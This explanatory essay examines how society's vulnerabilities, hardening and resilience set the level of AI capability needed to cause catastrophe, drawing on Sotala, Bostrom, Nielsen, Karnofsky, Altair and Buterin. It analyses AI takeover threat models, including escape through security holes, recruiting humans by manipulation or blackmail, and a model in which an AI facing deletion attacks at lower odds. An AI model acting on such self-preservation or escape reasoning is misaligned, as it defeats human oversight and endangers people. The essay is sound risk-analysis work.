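# How society's vulnerabilities affect how capable an AI must be to cause catastrophe

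## What the claim says and the terms it uses

People who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked how capable a system would have to be before it could do harm on the scale of a war or a pandemic. The harm might come from people using the system or from a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Most discussions focus on the system alone, and specifically on how much smarter than a human it is and at which tasks.

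A common view is that an AI would have to be much smarter than people to cause a catastrophe, and that one only slightly smarter poses little risk. Humanity has numbers, wealth, armies and control of the physical world, and a small edge in intelligence seems insufficient to overcome these advantages. Even the standard argument for worrying about AI relies on a large gap in intelligence. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* summarizes that argument, in which AI systems gather power and resources more easily than humans because of their "far greater intelligence".

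Some sceptics doubt that even a large intelligence gap would be enough for an AI to cause catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) discusses the argument that the physicist Stephen Hawking was much smarter than a cat, yet could not predict its behaviour especially well and had little control over it because of his physical limitations. MIRI itself holds that general abilities help with planning and invention, which help in winning conflicts, and that machine minds would be easier than brains to redesign and scale up. The example does show that the value of an intelligence gap depends on the surroundings, since the same Hawking could control the same cat if he had an assistant and a closed room, but it gives little reason to feel reassured about AI.

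The rival claim is that the danger threshold depends on both the AI and the world it operates in. The threshold is the lowest level of capability at which an AI could cause a catastrophe of a stated size. On this view, an AI whose abilities stay the same can become dangerous because hospitals have connected their equipment to the internet, and less dangerous because engineers have fixed the software. Kaj Sotala, who wrote on AI risk for the Foundational Research Institute, made this point about AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related point about technology in general, which he called the vulnerable world hypothesis.

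### Locks, burglars and routes

The danger threshold depends on society's vulnerabilities, just as the skill a burglar needs depends on the lock. A cheap padlock stops a passer-by but not a burglar with a set of picks. Any figure for the threshold therefore applies only to the world at a particular time.

A route is one sequence of steps by which an AI could bring about a catastrophe. A house has several routes too. Suppose a burglar can pick the front lock, which takes skill 6 on a ten-point scale, climb through the back window, which takes 3, or talk the cleaner out of a key, which takes 4. The threshold for this house is 3, since the burglar needs only one way in. If the owner bars the window and so raises its difficulty to 9, the threshold rises only to 4, because the cleaner is now the easiest way in. In symbols, if $c_r(w)$ is the capability that route $r$ requires in world $w$, the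 danger threshold is

$$T(w) = \min_r c_r(w).$$

Making a route to catastrophe harder therefore raises the threshold only if that route was the easiest, and then only to the level of the next easiest. The easiest route may be one nobody has thought of, so an estimate based on known routes is at best an upper bound on the true threshold.

The formula simplifies capability to a single number. A real system may be excellent at finding software flaws but poor at guiding laboratory work, and different routes to catastrophe require different skills. A new skill or a connection to a new network can therefore open a route for an AI even if its general intelligence has not increased. Such changes can move the threshold itself, whereas a general gain in ability only brings the system closer to it.

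The term "attack surface" comes from computer security. *Attack surface*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For the house, these are the doors, the windows, the letterbox and, less obviously, the cleaner. For society, they include hospital software, companies that sell DNA by post and officials whom a persuasive message could mislead. A larger attack surface gives an attacker more routes, and so more chances that one of them is easy. It does not by itself mean a low threshold, since a house with forty barred windows may be harder to enter than a hut with one open door.

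Hardening is any change to the world, rather than to the AI, that makes a route harder to complete or less damaging. For example, a better lock makes it harder for a burglar to get in, and a safe bolted to the floor limits what a burglar can take. Training an AI to refuse harmful requests is not hardening, because it changes the AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) uses a similar term, adaptation, to mean reducing the expected harm without changing which AI capabilities developers build or how those capabilities spread.

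Resilience is society's capacity to absorb, respond to and recover from harm, including its capacity to keep adapting. A household with insurance, copies of its documents and a neighbour with a spare bed is resilient to burglary even if its locks are bad. The UN General Assembly's *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* defines resilience similarly, but also includes the ability to resist a hazard. For AI, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, divide resilience into coping capacity, which covers what a society can use immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and stockpiles of medicine, and adaptive capacity, which covers policies that reshape risk over years. They note that the two can conflict, since coping tends to mean restoring the old arrangements and adapting may mean abandoning them. Resilience affects the danger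 threshold because many harms become catastrophic only if they last. An AI must be far more capable to keep a country's electricity off for two months, while engineers work to restore it, than to cut it for two hours.

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to defend in a given domain. If a £20 pick opens any lock costing less than £500, the balance in locks favours burglars. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, trace the concept to international relations, where scholars use it to judge how likely states are to fight. They think attackers will often have the advantage with AI, because exploiting one existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than defending everything. But they also think the same system can favour attack in one domain and defence in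 another, and they call the overall balance unclear. Even where the balance favours attack, the threshold for causing a catastrophe can be high. Nuclear missiles are cheap compared with any reliable shield against them, but building them has so far taken the resources of a state.

### How large a harm

The word "dangerous" is ambiguous unless the size of the harm is specified. Bundy (2016), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, argued that the real threat comes from machines that are too dumb, and that such machines endanger individual humans but not humanity. Someone whose brother was killed by a badly programmed car could accept all of this and still call the car dangerous, because they would be counting harm to one person. "Could" also needs a probability, since a system with a one per cent chance of causing catastrophe is different from one that would probably succeed.

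The threshold stays the same or rises as the stated size of the harm grows, because any AI able to kill at least ten million people is also able to kill at least a thousand.

Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". He was thinking mainly of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Sotala thought this bar was too high for judging whether an AI is a catastrophic risk, because an AI could destroy humanity, or a large part of it, in an attack that also destroyed the AI. That would be a catastrophe even though the AI never dominated the world. He therefore introduced the term major strategic advantage, which an AI has when its technology and other assets are enough to make it a catastrophic risk to society,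 whether or not it could also dominate the world. He adopted an existing standard for "catastrophic", which is serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths.

An AI can have a major strategic advantage without having a decisive one. For example, an AI might be able to use accomplices to release a disease that kills twenty million people, but run in data centres that the surviving governments would find and switch off within a month. It could cause a catastrophe but would have no prospect of ruling afterwards, because domination requires surviving the response. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, adds that domination may require being safe from future attacks as well as existing ones.

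According to the same entry, the notion is relative to the agent's situation. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Because an advantage is always over somebody, the rival claim is to that extent close to true by definition, and it would be hard to find anyone who rejects it outright. People disagree about how far the threshold moves when the world changes, and whether defenders can move it far enough to matter.

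### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Disaster researchers met a version of this problem long before AI. A strong earthquake in an empty desert is not a disaster, so the strength of the shaking cannot be the whole of the risk. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk*, a page on a UN-run site about disaster reduction, gives the usual formula:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

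The hazard is an event such as an earthquake or a storm, described by its intensity and its likelihood at a given place. Exposure is the people, buildings and other assets in its path. Vulnerability is how easily the event harms them. Risk is the product of these three terms, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

Two earthquakes in early 2010 illustrate these terms. Chile's, at magnitude 8.8, released about 500 times as much energy as Haiti's, at magnitude 7.0, according to Lovett in *Why Chile fared better than Haiti*. Yet Haiti's killed almost 400 times as many people, with 222,570 dead compared with 562 in Chile, according to Florida International University's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath*. Lovett points to building codes, which affect vulnerability. But exposure differed too. The Haitian earthquake was shallow and struck a few miles from Port-au-Prince, the crowded capital,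 whereas the Chilean one was deeper, offshore and near a thinly populated coast, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chile's earthquake 500 times more powerful than Haiti's* (2010). Better buildings therefore can't explain the whole difference in deaths. The same university figures put financial damage higher in Chile, at $32.7 billion compared with $8.7 billion in Haiti, in 2015 dollars, so a stated size of harm has to specify its unit.

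Exposure alone can determine the outcome. PreventionWeb's *Exposure* compares two typhoons of the highest category that formed within weeks of each other in the north-west Pacific in 2013. Lekima, with winds of about 240 kilometres an hour, hit no people or property. Haiyan, which was stronger at 315, affected 11 million people and caused more than 6,000 casualties. According to PreventionWeb's *Vulnerability*, vulnerability explains why some hazards that are not extreme lead to extreme disasters. The claim about the danger threshold is very nearly the same, with "AI" in place of "hazard".

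Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, applied the three terms to threats to humanity's survival, including AI. They describe a hazard as what kills us, a vulnerability as how we die, and exposure as the interface between the two. They also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come from omission, such as a defence that nobody built, and others from negligence, such as design flaws in computer chips used worldwide. A few are deliberate, as when an intelligence service learns of a hole in infrastructure software and keeps it open for use against a rival state. They remark of AI, "cynically" by their own account, that human-level intelligence seems more than enough to pose an array of existential risks.

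For AI, the hazard is the system's capability together with whatever turns it towards harm, whether a user's instructions or the system's own goals. Exposure is what the system can reach, and vulnerability is how badly those things fail under attack. A water plant that runs flawed software but has no network connection is vulnerable but not exposed to a remote attacker, while a well-defended bank is constantly exposed but not very vulnerable. Hardening reduces exposure and vulnerability, while making AI systems safer, or not building them, reduces the hazard.

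Society's vulnerability is difficult to measure. Gandhi and colleagues propose indicators such as a country's reliance on digital services, its rate of installing software patches and its medical stockpiles. When they tried the method on Australia, they found gaps, for instance in supplies for health emergencies. But they found it hard to judge whether Australia's performance was good enough, because there was no agreed standard of adequate resilience and no scores from other countries for comparison. Such indicators can guide spending toward weak spots, but they can't yet be used to determine the level of AI capability at which a country stops being safe.

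Unlike an earthquake, an intelligent attacker looks for the place where exposure and vulnerability are worst. An earthquake strikes wherever the fault lies, so raising the average quality of buildings saves lives roughly in proportion. Good average defences may help little against an attacker because, as with the burglar's three routes, the easiest option determines how capable the attacker must be.

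Disaster research also gives some reason to doubt that hardening helps. PreventionWeb cites growing evidence that exposure matters more than vulnerability in extreme hazards. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 endangered everyone in its path, rich or poor, and only moving people out of the way in time could have saved lives. Liu and colleagues go further for a small class of hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure become marginal or even irrelevant. Their examples come from physics, such as an experiment that makes the region around the Earth uninhabitable. People who expect hardening to do little against a superintelligence are in effect placing superintelligence in that class, and whether it belongs there is one of the main points in dispute.

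### Misuse and misaligned AI

Misuse means that people decide to do harm and an AI helps them. A misaligned AI pursues a harmful course itself, perhaps against the wishes of everyone who built or runs it. Preventing the two requires quite different policies, and even misuse has no single remedy. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* warns that some risks call for measures that seem to contradict each other, since steps against terrorists can increase surveillance.

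The claim about the danger threshold applies both to people who misuse AI and to AI systems that act on their own, because both depend largely on the same vulnerabilities in society. A virus spreads through an unvaccinated city in the same way whoever released it. A criminal gang and a runaway program can exploit the same flaw in a pump's control software, and repairing the flaw stops both from using it.

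The same world can still have one danger threshold for misuse and another for a misaligned AI acting alone. In misuse, the AI has to supply only what its users lack. A trained virologist with a laboratory needs far less help than an amateur, so the AI capability needed to cause a catastrophe depends on who is using it. A misaligned AI starts without a body or legal standing and may have to hide from its developers, but it might also work faster than any human group and run as many copies of itself.

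Some defences work only on people. The prospect of prison deters many would-be attackers but would not obviously deter an AI. Checking customers' names against a list of known extremists gives a supplier some protection against those extremists, but almost none against an AI that orders through an unsuspecting company with a clean record.

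## The argument that the danger threshold depends on the world

Kaj Sotala made this argument in a 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, and summarized it in a blog post, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. He was answering a common criticism of work on AI risk. Most of that work described a single scenario, in which a research group builds an AI with general intelligence that becomes superintelligent, escapes, and takes over the world. Critics objected that this scenario has too many specific details to be likely. Sotala agreed, but argued that other scenarios also end in catastrophe, including some in which the AI never becomes superintelligent, and that only one of them has to come true.

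### Only the abilities that matter

Bostrom's book and similar works argue that an AI could become superintelligent and that a superintelligence could take over the world. The second claim is easy to accept because a superintelligence has, by assumption, every mental ability a takeover requires. Sotala considered an AI with only those abilities. It might be hopeless at poetry and chess, and many people would hesitate to call it intelligent, but it would still be as dangerous as the superintelligence because a takeover requires neither.

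Sotala uses the term "crucial capabilities" for abilities that could be enough to cause a catastrophe. He discusses biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and expects there are others. He can also answer sceptics who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions, by arguing that an AI has to excel only in the ones that let it do damage.

How skilled an AI must be to cause catastrophe depends on the circumstances. One can ignore them for a superintelligence by assuming it can do practically anything, but not for a less capable AI. For example, Sotala says that the level of skill in biological warfare that would pose a major risk depends on the world's skill in biological defence. The same virus is less of a threat to a country that can produce a new vaccine in a month than to one that needs a year.

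The full chapter, published in Polish translation as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), gives a general rule that an AI could be a catastrophic risk if its offensive abilities in some key domain are enough to defeat the existing defences.

Sotala's other example is the person who controls a nuclear power's arsenal, who could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. Sotala adds that the American and Russian arsenals could probably kill most of humanity, and that the Soviet Union could once produce 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox virus a year. In his view, the values of the people in charge have kept these weapons from causing a catastrophe, since using them doesn't take superhuman ability.

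The nuclear example shows that the state of the world matters, since control of the presidency would be far less deadly if nobody had built the missiles. But it doesn't show that a human-level AI could start a nuclear war. A president can launch missiles because of the office, which is hard to win. An AI without launch authority would have to acquire it or persuade someone who has it, and either might take extraordinary ability.

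### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes a version of this argument about technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care, and it cannot put a ball back once drawn.

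Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. He imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he couldn't explain to other physicists why they should stop publishing without revealing it. If the US government closed its physics departments, idle physicists would speculate about the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. Confiscating glass and batteries might become politically possible after a few cities had been destroyed, but people would hide some of these materials. The tiny fraction of people who want to destroy a city still amounts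 to hundreds in a large population, and Bostrom expects many cities to be destroyed even in his optimistic version.

The people in this imagined world are no cleverer than real people. A physics student who could do little harm in reality can destroy a city there because the method is easier.

Bostrom defines the vulnerable world hypothesis more exactly. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

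- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than a billion people, over a hundred times Sotala's figure of ten million. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

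How easy a technology must be to use before it makes the world vulnerable depends on how much damage each use does. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year. If they can make one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes, the world may not be vulnerable in his sense, because most cities would probably survive. If they can make a disease that kills billions from a single release, the world is vulnerable, because only one such team has to succeed. Both projects take the same skill, but the harm from the disease spreads much further. Limiting the spread of a disease therefore affects how skilled an attacker must be to cause a catastrophe, even if it does nothing to stop the attack.

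A vulnerability can also end. In the easy-nukes world, it begins when someone discovers the method and ends when people can affordably prevent the explosions from doing unacceptable damage. Bostrom warns that such protection may be impossible for some technologies, perhaps including nuclear weapons. The world would then stay vulnerable unless policing and global governance became much stronger.

In another of his examples, the incentives change but nobody becomes more capable of destruction. He imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track. Neither side could then have counted on striking back, so whichever side attacked first would have survived fairly well, and mutual fear could have started a war. The danger threshold misses this kind of vulnerability because it measures what an attacker could do, not how much reason the attacker has to do it.

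### Recipes for ruin

Easy nukes could suggest that the danger depends only on physics, in which case people could do little about it. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, at first held a similar view. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) discusses "recipes for ruin", which are simple, easily executed ways of causing immense destruction that are almost impossible to govern. He had thought that the laws of physics and existing technology determine whether such recipes exist.

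He came to think this was too simple, and gives pandemics as an example. Whether a virus can cause one depends partly on how well people's immune systems can make antibodies against it, which is a product of history as well as physics. Similarly, fire is much easier to deal with in a city that has fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building codes.

This step links the vulnerable world hypothesis to hardening. People can change how many of them are immune to a disease and what their walls are made of, though not how much plutonium a bomb needs. Nielsen's examples do not show that every recipe for ruin depends on conditions people can change, and some might work whatever precautions people take.

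It may also be hard to tell in advance which recipes exist. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains thinly coated in magnesium oxide. Fire would be practically unknown there, because carbon dioxide normally puts fires out. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so someone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. The inhabitants would need a good knowledge of chemistry to see the danger. Nielsen says he has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

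Nielsen calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, humanity is extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life but now doubts it. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum, and thinks people's positions on it explain much of their disagreement about AI.

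Two later essays apply the idea to AI. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), about artificial superintelligence (ASI), Nielsen argues that the amount of destructive power AI confers matters most, whether people or machines use it. A superintelligence could quickly find recipes for destruction that humans would have needed centuries to find, or would have missed entirely. Developers can train their own systems to refuse dangerous requests, but others will build systems that don't refuse, or remove the restrictions from existing ones. So in Nielsen's view, keeping each AI under its owner's control would not make a vulnerable world safe.

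Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that humanity has usually let technologies develop and dealt with problems as they arose, as it did with the ozone hole. He expects this to keep working in the short term, but over a longer period he expects AI to improve faster than institutions can adapt. He says a sceptic might answer that if someone in 5000 BCE had heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, ruin would have seemed certain, but people then developed the rule of law and democracy. Nielsen accepts that better governance helped a lot, but thinks it would be foolish to assume it will improve fast enough again.

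By *Which Future?* (2026), he had come to think it better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He says the answer changes over time. In 1900 the great powers could do enormous damage but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he writes, bioengineering has plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups with far fewer resources. If he is right, the threshold has fallen a long way since 1900, while human intelligence has hardly changed.

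Nielsen compares training an AI to be safe with trying to make matches safe. Societies deal with fire mainly by changing the match's surroundings, and the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. He calls the equivalent for AI external alignment, and says that making the outside world safe has historically been slower, far more expensive and less rewarded by the market than making a product safe. The comparison is imperfect because fire does not spread by targeting the weakest defences, and a match cannot refuse a user, as an AI at least sometimes can.

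### A route is as hard as its hardest step

Nuclear weapons also show why a route to catastrophe can be very hard even when most of its steps are easy. Nielsen estimates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, thought that making a crude bomb was alarmingly simple for someone who already had the plutonium. Yet the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, and no terrorist group is known to have built a bomb. The hard part is still getting material that can sustain a chain reaction, and a small group of states controls most of it.

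The formula for the danger threshold can include this. An attacker has to complete every step of a route, so the route requires as much capability as its hardest step. If $d_s(w)$ is the capability that step $s$ requires in world $w$, then

$$T(w) = \min_r \max_{s \in r} d_s(w).$$

The attacker takes the route whose hardest step is easiest. Sotala, Bostrom and Nielsen do not use this model, and the numbers below are only illustrative.

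Suppose capability is a score from 0 to 100 and defenders know of three routes to a catastrophe. Route A has steps that require 40, 70 and 55, so it needs an AI with a score of 70. Route B has steps that require 60, 35 and 50, so it needs 60. Route C has steps that require 20, 90 and 65, so it needs 90. A fourth route, which nobody has listed, needs 80.

| State of the world | Route A | Route B | Route C | Threshold on the listed routes | True threshold |
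|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Only B hardened | 70 | 85 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Only C hardened | 70 | 60 | 99 | 60 | 60 |
| A and B hardened | 85 | 85 | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| All three hardened | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 80 |

As with the burglar's house, hardening route B by 25 points raises the threshold by only 10, from 60 to 70, and hardening route C doesn't raise it at all. The unlisted route makes no difference at first. But once A and B both stand at 85, defenders who trust their list wrongly believe they are safe from an AI that scores 82. The unlisted route stands at 80, so further work on the three listed routes can't raise the threshold above that. People who expect hardening to do little argue that a superintelligence would always have an unlisted route.

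Although the attacker can choose between routes, defenders need to harden only one step in each. Raising any one step of route B to 85 raises the capability needed for the whole route to 85, so defenders can pick whichever step is easiest to harden. If A and B share a step, such as buying the same piece of equipment, a single control on its sale can harden both.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an offensive AI can break the entire defence by winning in any one domain sufficient for takeover. It still recommends several imperfect layers of defence, so that one layer covers the holes in another (the "Swiss cheese" principle).

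Layers help more than the formula suggests, because the formula treats each step as certain success or certain failure. An AI that has an 80 per cent chance of completing each of five independent steps has only a 33 per cent chance of completing all five, so making an easier step harder can still help. But extra routes also add more risk than the formula suggests. If the AI can try three such routes independently, it has about a 70 per cent chance of completing at least one. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* sets out the general rule. A disaster that needs several conditions together is no more likely than the least likely of them, while a disaster that any of several conditions can cause is at least as likely as the most likely of them.

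A single score also hides how one ability can substitute for another. Sotala points out that an AI skilled at social manipulation could use it to find collaborators with skills in other fields, and that cyberwarfare can uncover material for blackmail. If a step requires a laboratory skill of 70, a very persuasive AI with a skill of only 30 may still be able to complete it by recruiting a biologist. An AI with uneven abilities can therefore reach the danger threshold sooner than its weakest scores suggest.

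### Copies, motives and access

The argument shows that the danger threshold can vary, but not by how much. The "easy nukes" thought experiment shows that the difference could in principle be enormous, but it changes physics, which no government can do. How much hardening would raise the threshold depends on the gaps between the capability levels that real routes to catastrophe require. If the three easiest routes required levels of 60, 61 and 62, years of work to close the first would raise the threshold by one point. If they required 60, 95 and 98, closing the first would remove most of the danger. Sotala, Bostrom and Nielsen do not estimate these gaps.

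Some evidence also weighs against Sotala's suggestion that people's values, more than any lack of ability, have prevented catastrophe. Nielsen describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about an apocalypse in the 1990s. It had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and according to the historian Charles Townshend, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. The cult had the motive and much of the material, so other obstacles must have kept it from killing far more people. Sotala's suggestion is more plausible for heads of state, who have working weapons and trained people to use them.

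The threshold also depends on things other than society's defences, such as how many copies of an AI are running. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being any smarter than people. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He assumes for the sake of argument that the copies all work together against humanity.

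If Karnofsky is right, more computing power could lower the capability each copy of an AI needs to cause catastrophe, even if no defence got worse. But his argument also relies on society's weaknesses. People could switch off the servers, so the AIs would need somewhere safe to run. He suggests that they might recruit human allies to rent property for them, or exploit security holes in the companies that run them. Stronger defences could make both harder.

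An AI's motives matter too, because an AI that could cause a catastrophe might have no reason to. Sotala uses a simple model by the researcher Carl Shulman. Let $P$ be the AI's estimate of its chance of success, and let $S$, $F$ and $C$ be the value it places on succeeding, on failing and on continuing to cooperate. A rational AI attacks if $P S + (1-P)F > C$. If success is worth more to it than failure, this means

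$$P > \frac{C-F}{S-F}.$$

Suppose an AI values a successful attack at 100, a failed attack at 0 and cooperation at 40. It will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 40 per cent. If it learns that its developers plan to delete it, cooperation may be worth only 5, and it will attack if it thinks its chance is above 5 per cent. An attack has become more likely, even though the AI's capability and the danger threshold have not changed.

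The outside world also affects this calculation. An AI that relies on human workers for its electricity would harm itself by killing them, and Sotala lists a high level of existing automation among the factors that make an attack more likely. Motives can also change how capable an AI must be to attack. An AI that valued the lives of people now living would have to take power by less destructive means, which might require more sophisticated skills.

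In *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, Alex Altair stresses an AI's access, meaning which tools, networks and machines its deployment lets it reach and what it may do there without approval. He asks why no human has ever taken over the world and whether the same obstacles would stop an AI of roughly human ability. Some might, because people tend to combine against anyone who gains too much power, and an AI that killed everyone would have nobody to repair its hard drives. Other obstacles are weaker for an AI, since it might copy itself, which would make it much harder to kill. Altair accepts that taking over the world might be too hard for such an AI, and guesses that this depends mostly on how much of the outside world it can reach. He thinks that in many cases a small change would make the difference between an AI that can't escape and one that already has.

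One commenter on Altair's post imagines a thousand obstacles, each with a one per cent chance of stopping a would-be ruler, and suggests that perhaps one in a thousand ambitious AIs would get through. That estimate is too high, because a single AI would have about one chance in 23,000, and a thousand independent attempts would have about a 4 per cent chance of producing a success. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would greatly raise that figure if their attempts were independent, but copies of the same AI might well fail at the same obstacle.

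Altair thinks these obstacles usefully constrain only an AI at about human level. A more capable AI, perhaps even one at the level of very able humans, might easily find ways around them, and his intuition is that the risk rises steeply from there.

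## The case that hardening can raise the threshold

Altair's intuition was that society's obstacles do little to constrain an AI well above human level. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more hopeful. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he grants a well-known scenario's premise that a superintelligence exists, but disputes its conclusion that the superintelligence kills everyone.

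Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 as their best guess about the next five years. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world and spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. By mid-2030 the remaining humans are in its way, so it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them silently infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors.

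### Only the attacker improves

Buterin objects that the leading AI in this scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's economy and defences stay roughly the same. Yet the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029 and lists nanobots as an emerging technology by 2030. A world with such medicine would be unlikely to still have the disease defences of 2025. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

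His objection is easy to state in terms of the danger threshold. Let $a(t)$ be the capability of the strongest AI at time $t$, and $w(t)$ the state of the world. A catastrophe is possible once

$$a(t) \geq T(w(t)).$$

On Buterin's reading, *AI 2027* treats the threshold for catastrophe as fixed while the AI's capability rises. Suppose that capability rises from 50 to 95 on a scale of 100. If the threshold stays at 60, the AI passes it early. If the same technology raises the threshold to 90, the AI passes it late, and if it raises the threshold to 97, the AI never does. These numbers are illustrative, and Buterin gives none himself. He has a good argument that the threshold would rise, but he doesn't show that it would rise as far as the AI's capability.

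He takes no position on whether superintelligence is dangerous by default. He expects it later than 2027, which helps his case because defenders would have longer to prepare. He admits that many of his proposed defences would be unrealistic to deploy soon in today's world. His argument therefore works best against an AI that attacks after technology has transformed the economy. An earlier attack would meet defences much like today's. Terrorists would not wait for that transformation, although a misaligned AI that still needed human workers might.

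### Dominance as a knob

Many people who worry about superintelligence take it as given that the leading AI could easily dispose of humanity, which leaves making that AI benevolent as the only hope. Buterin thinks that whether the leading AI has this much power is more like a knob, which people can turn by what they build. For his defences to protect more than a few enthusiasts, he says, three conditions must hold:

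- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI does not control them all.
- The leading AI can't hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
- The leading AI doesn't control the information people see so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

Buterin thinks the first condition could go either way. Governments might all come to depend on one contractor, such as the data company Palantir, or they might choose locally developed and open-source systems. He disagrees with pessimists, who usually consider the other two conditions hopeless. He expects secure software to favour the defender in the end, and he thinks people could have their own AI assistants to help them resist manipulation.

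All three conditions require defences that don't fail together. Suppose ten regions each have a 50 per cent chance of keeping their defences working during an attack. If the defences fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is about one in a thousand. If they all run the same software and would all fail from the same flaw, the chance is one in two, and adding another copy of the same system would not reduce it.

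Buterin's defences also don't have to be good enough for humans to win. He argues that a high probability of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. To see why, using Shulman's model, suppose the AI values complete success at 100, failure at 0 and its present position at 80. It will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 80 per cent, so defences that cut this chance from 95 to 70 per cent would stop it.

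This would make an attack less likely without raising the danger threshold. It also deters only an AI that has something to lose and believes the defences work. An AI facing deletion would still attack at 70 per cent, and a cult that wants the world to end might not care about the odds.

Buterin's argument is stronger support for a higher extinction threshold, and for fewer deaths in an attack that falls short of extinction, than for a higher threshold for killing ten million people. An attack that kills three billion people and leaves the rest alive has partially failed from the AI's point of view, and Buterin says that a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people do. He also leaves some weapons out of his biological argument, including mosquito-sized drones and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules), though he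 doubts that either would give the AI a sudden, clean victory.

Buterin generally prefers to "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. He complains that discussions of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis often assume that the only solution is a single dominant power that watches everyone. Where no such power exists, a state that builds up its means of hunting threats alarms its neighbours, who then build up theirs. A powerful AI could also take over a central security system and use it to attack, whereas it would be much harder to use a school's air filter to harm the pupils.

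Buterin calls his arguments speculative and warns against acting as though they were nearly certain. He says the same of *AI 2027*. He particularly worries about plans to build one dominant, well-behaved AI, because they could leave everyone else unable to resist if that AI proved misaligned.

### From a capability to its harm

The case for hardening doesn't depend on AI becoming superintelligent. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi, Hilary Greaves and two colleagues, starts from the falling cost of building AI. In 2020, the computing needed to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 took. GPT-3 has long been obsolete, but if newer abilities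 become cheaper in the same way, restrictions on AI developers will have to cover more and more people.

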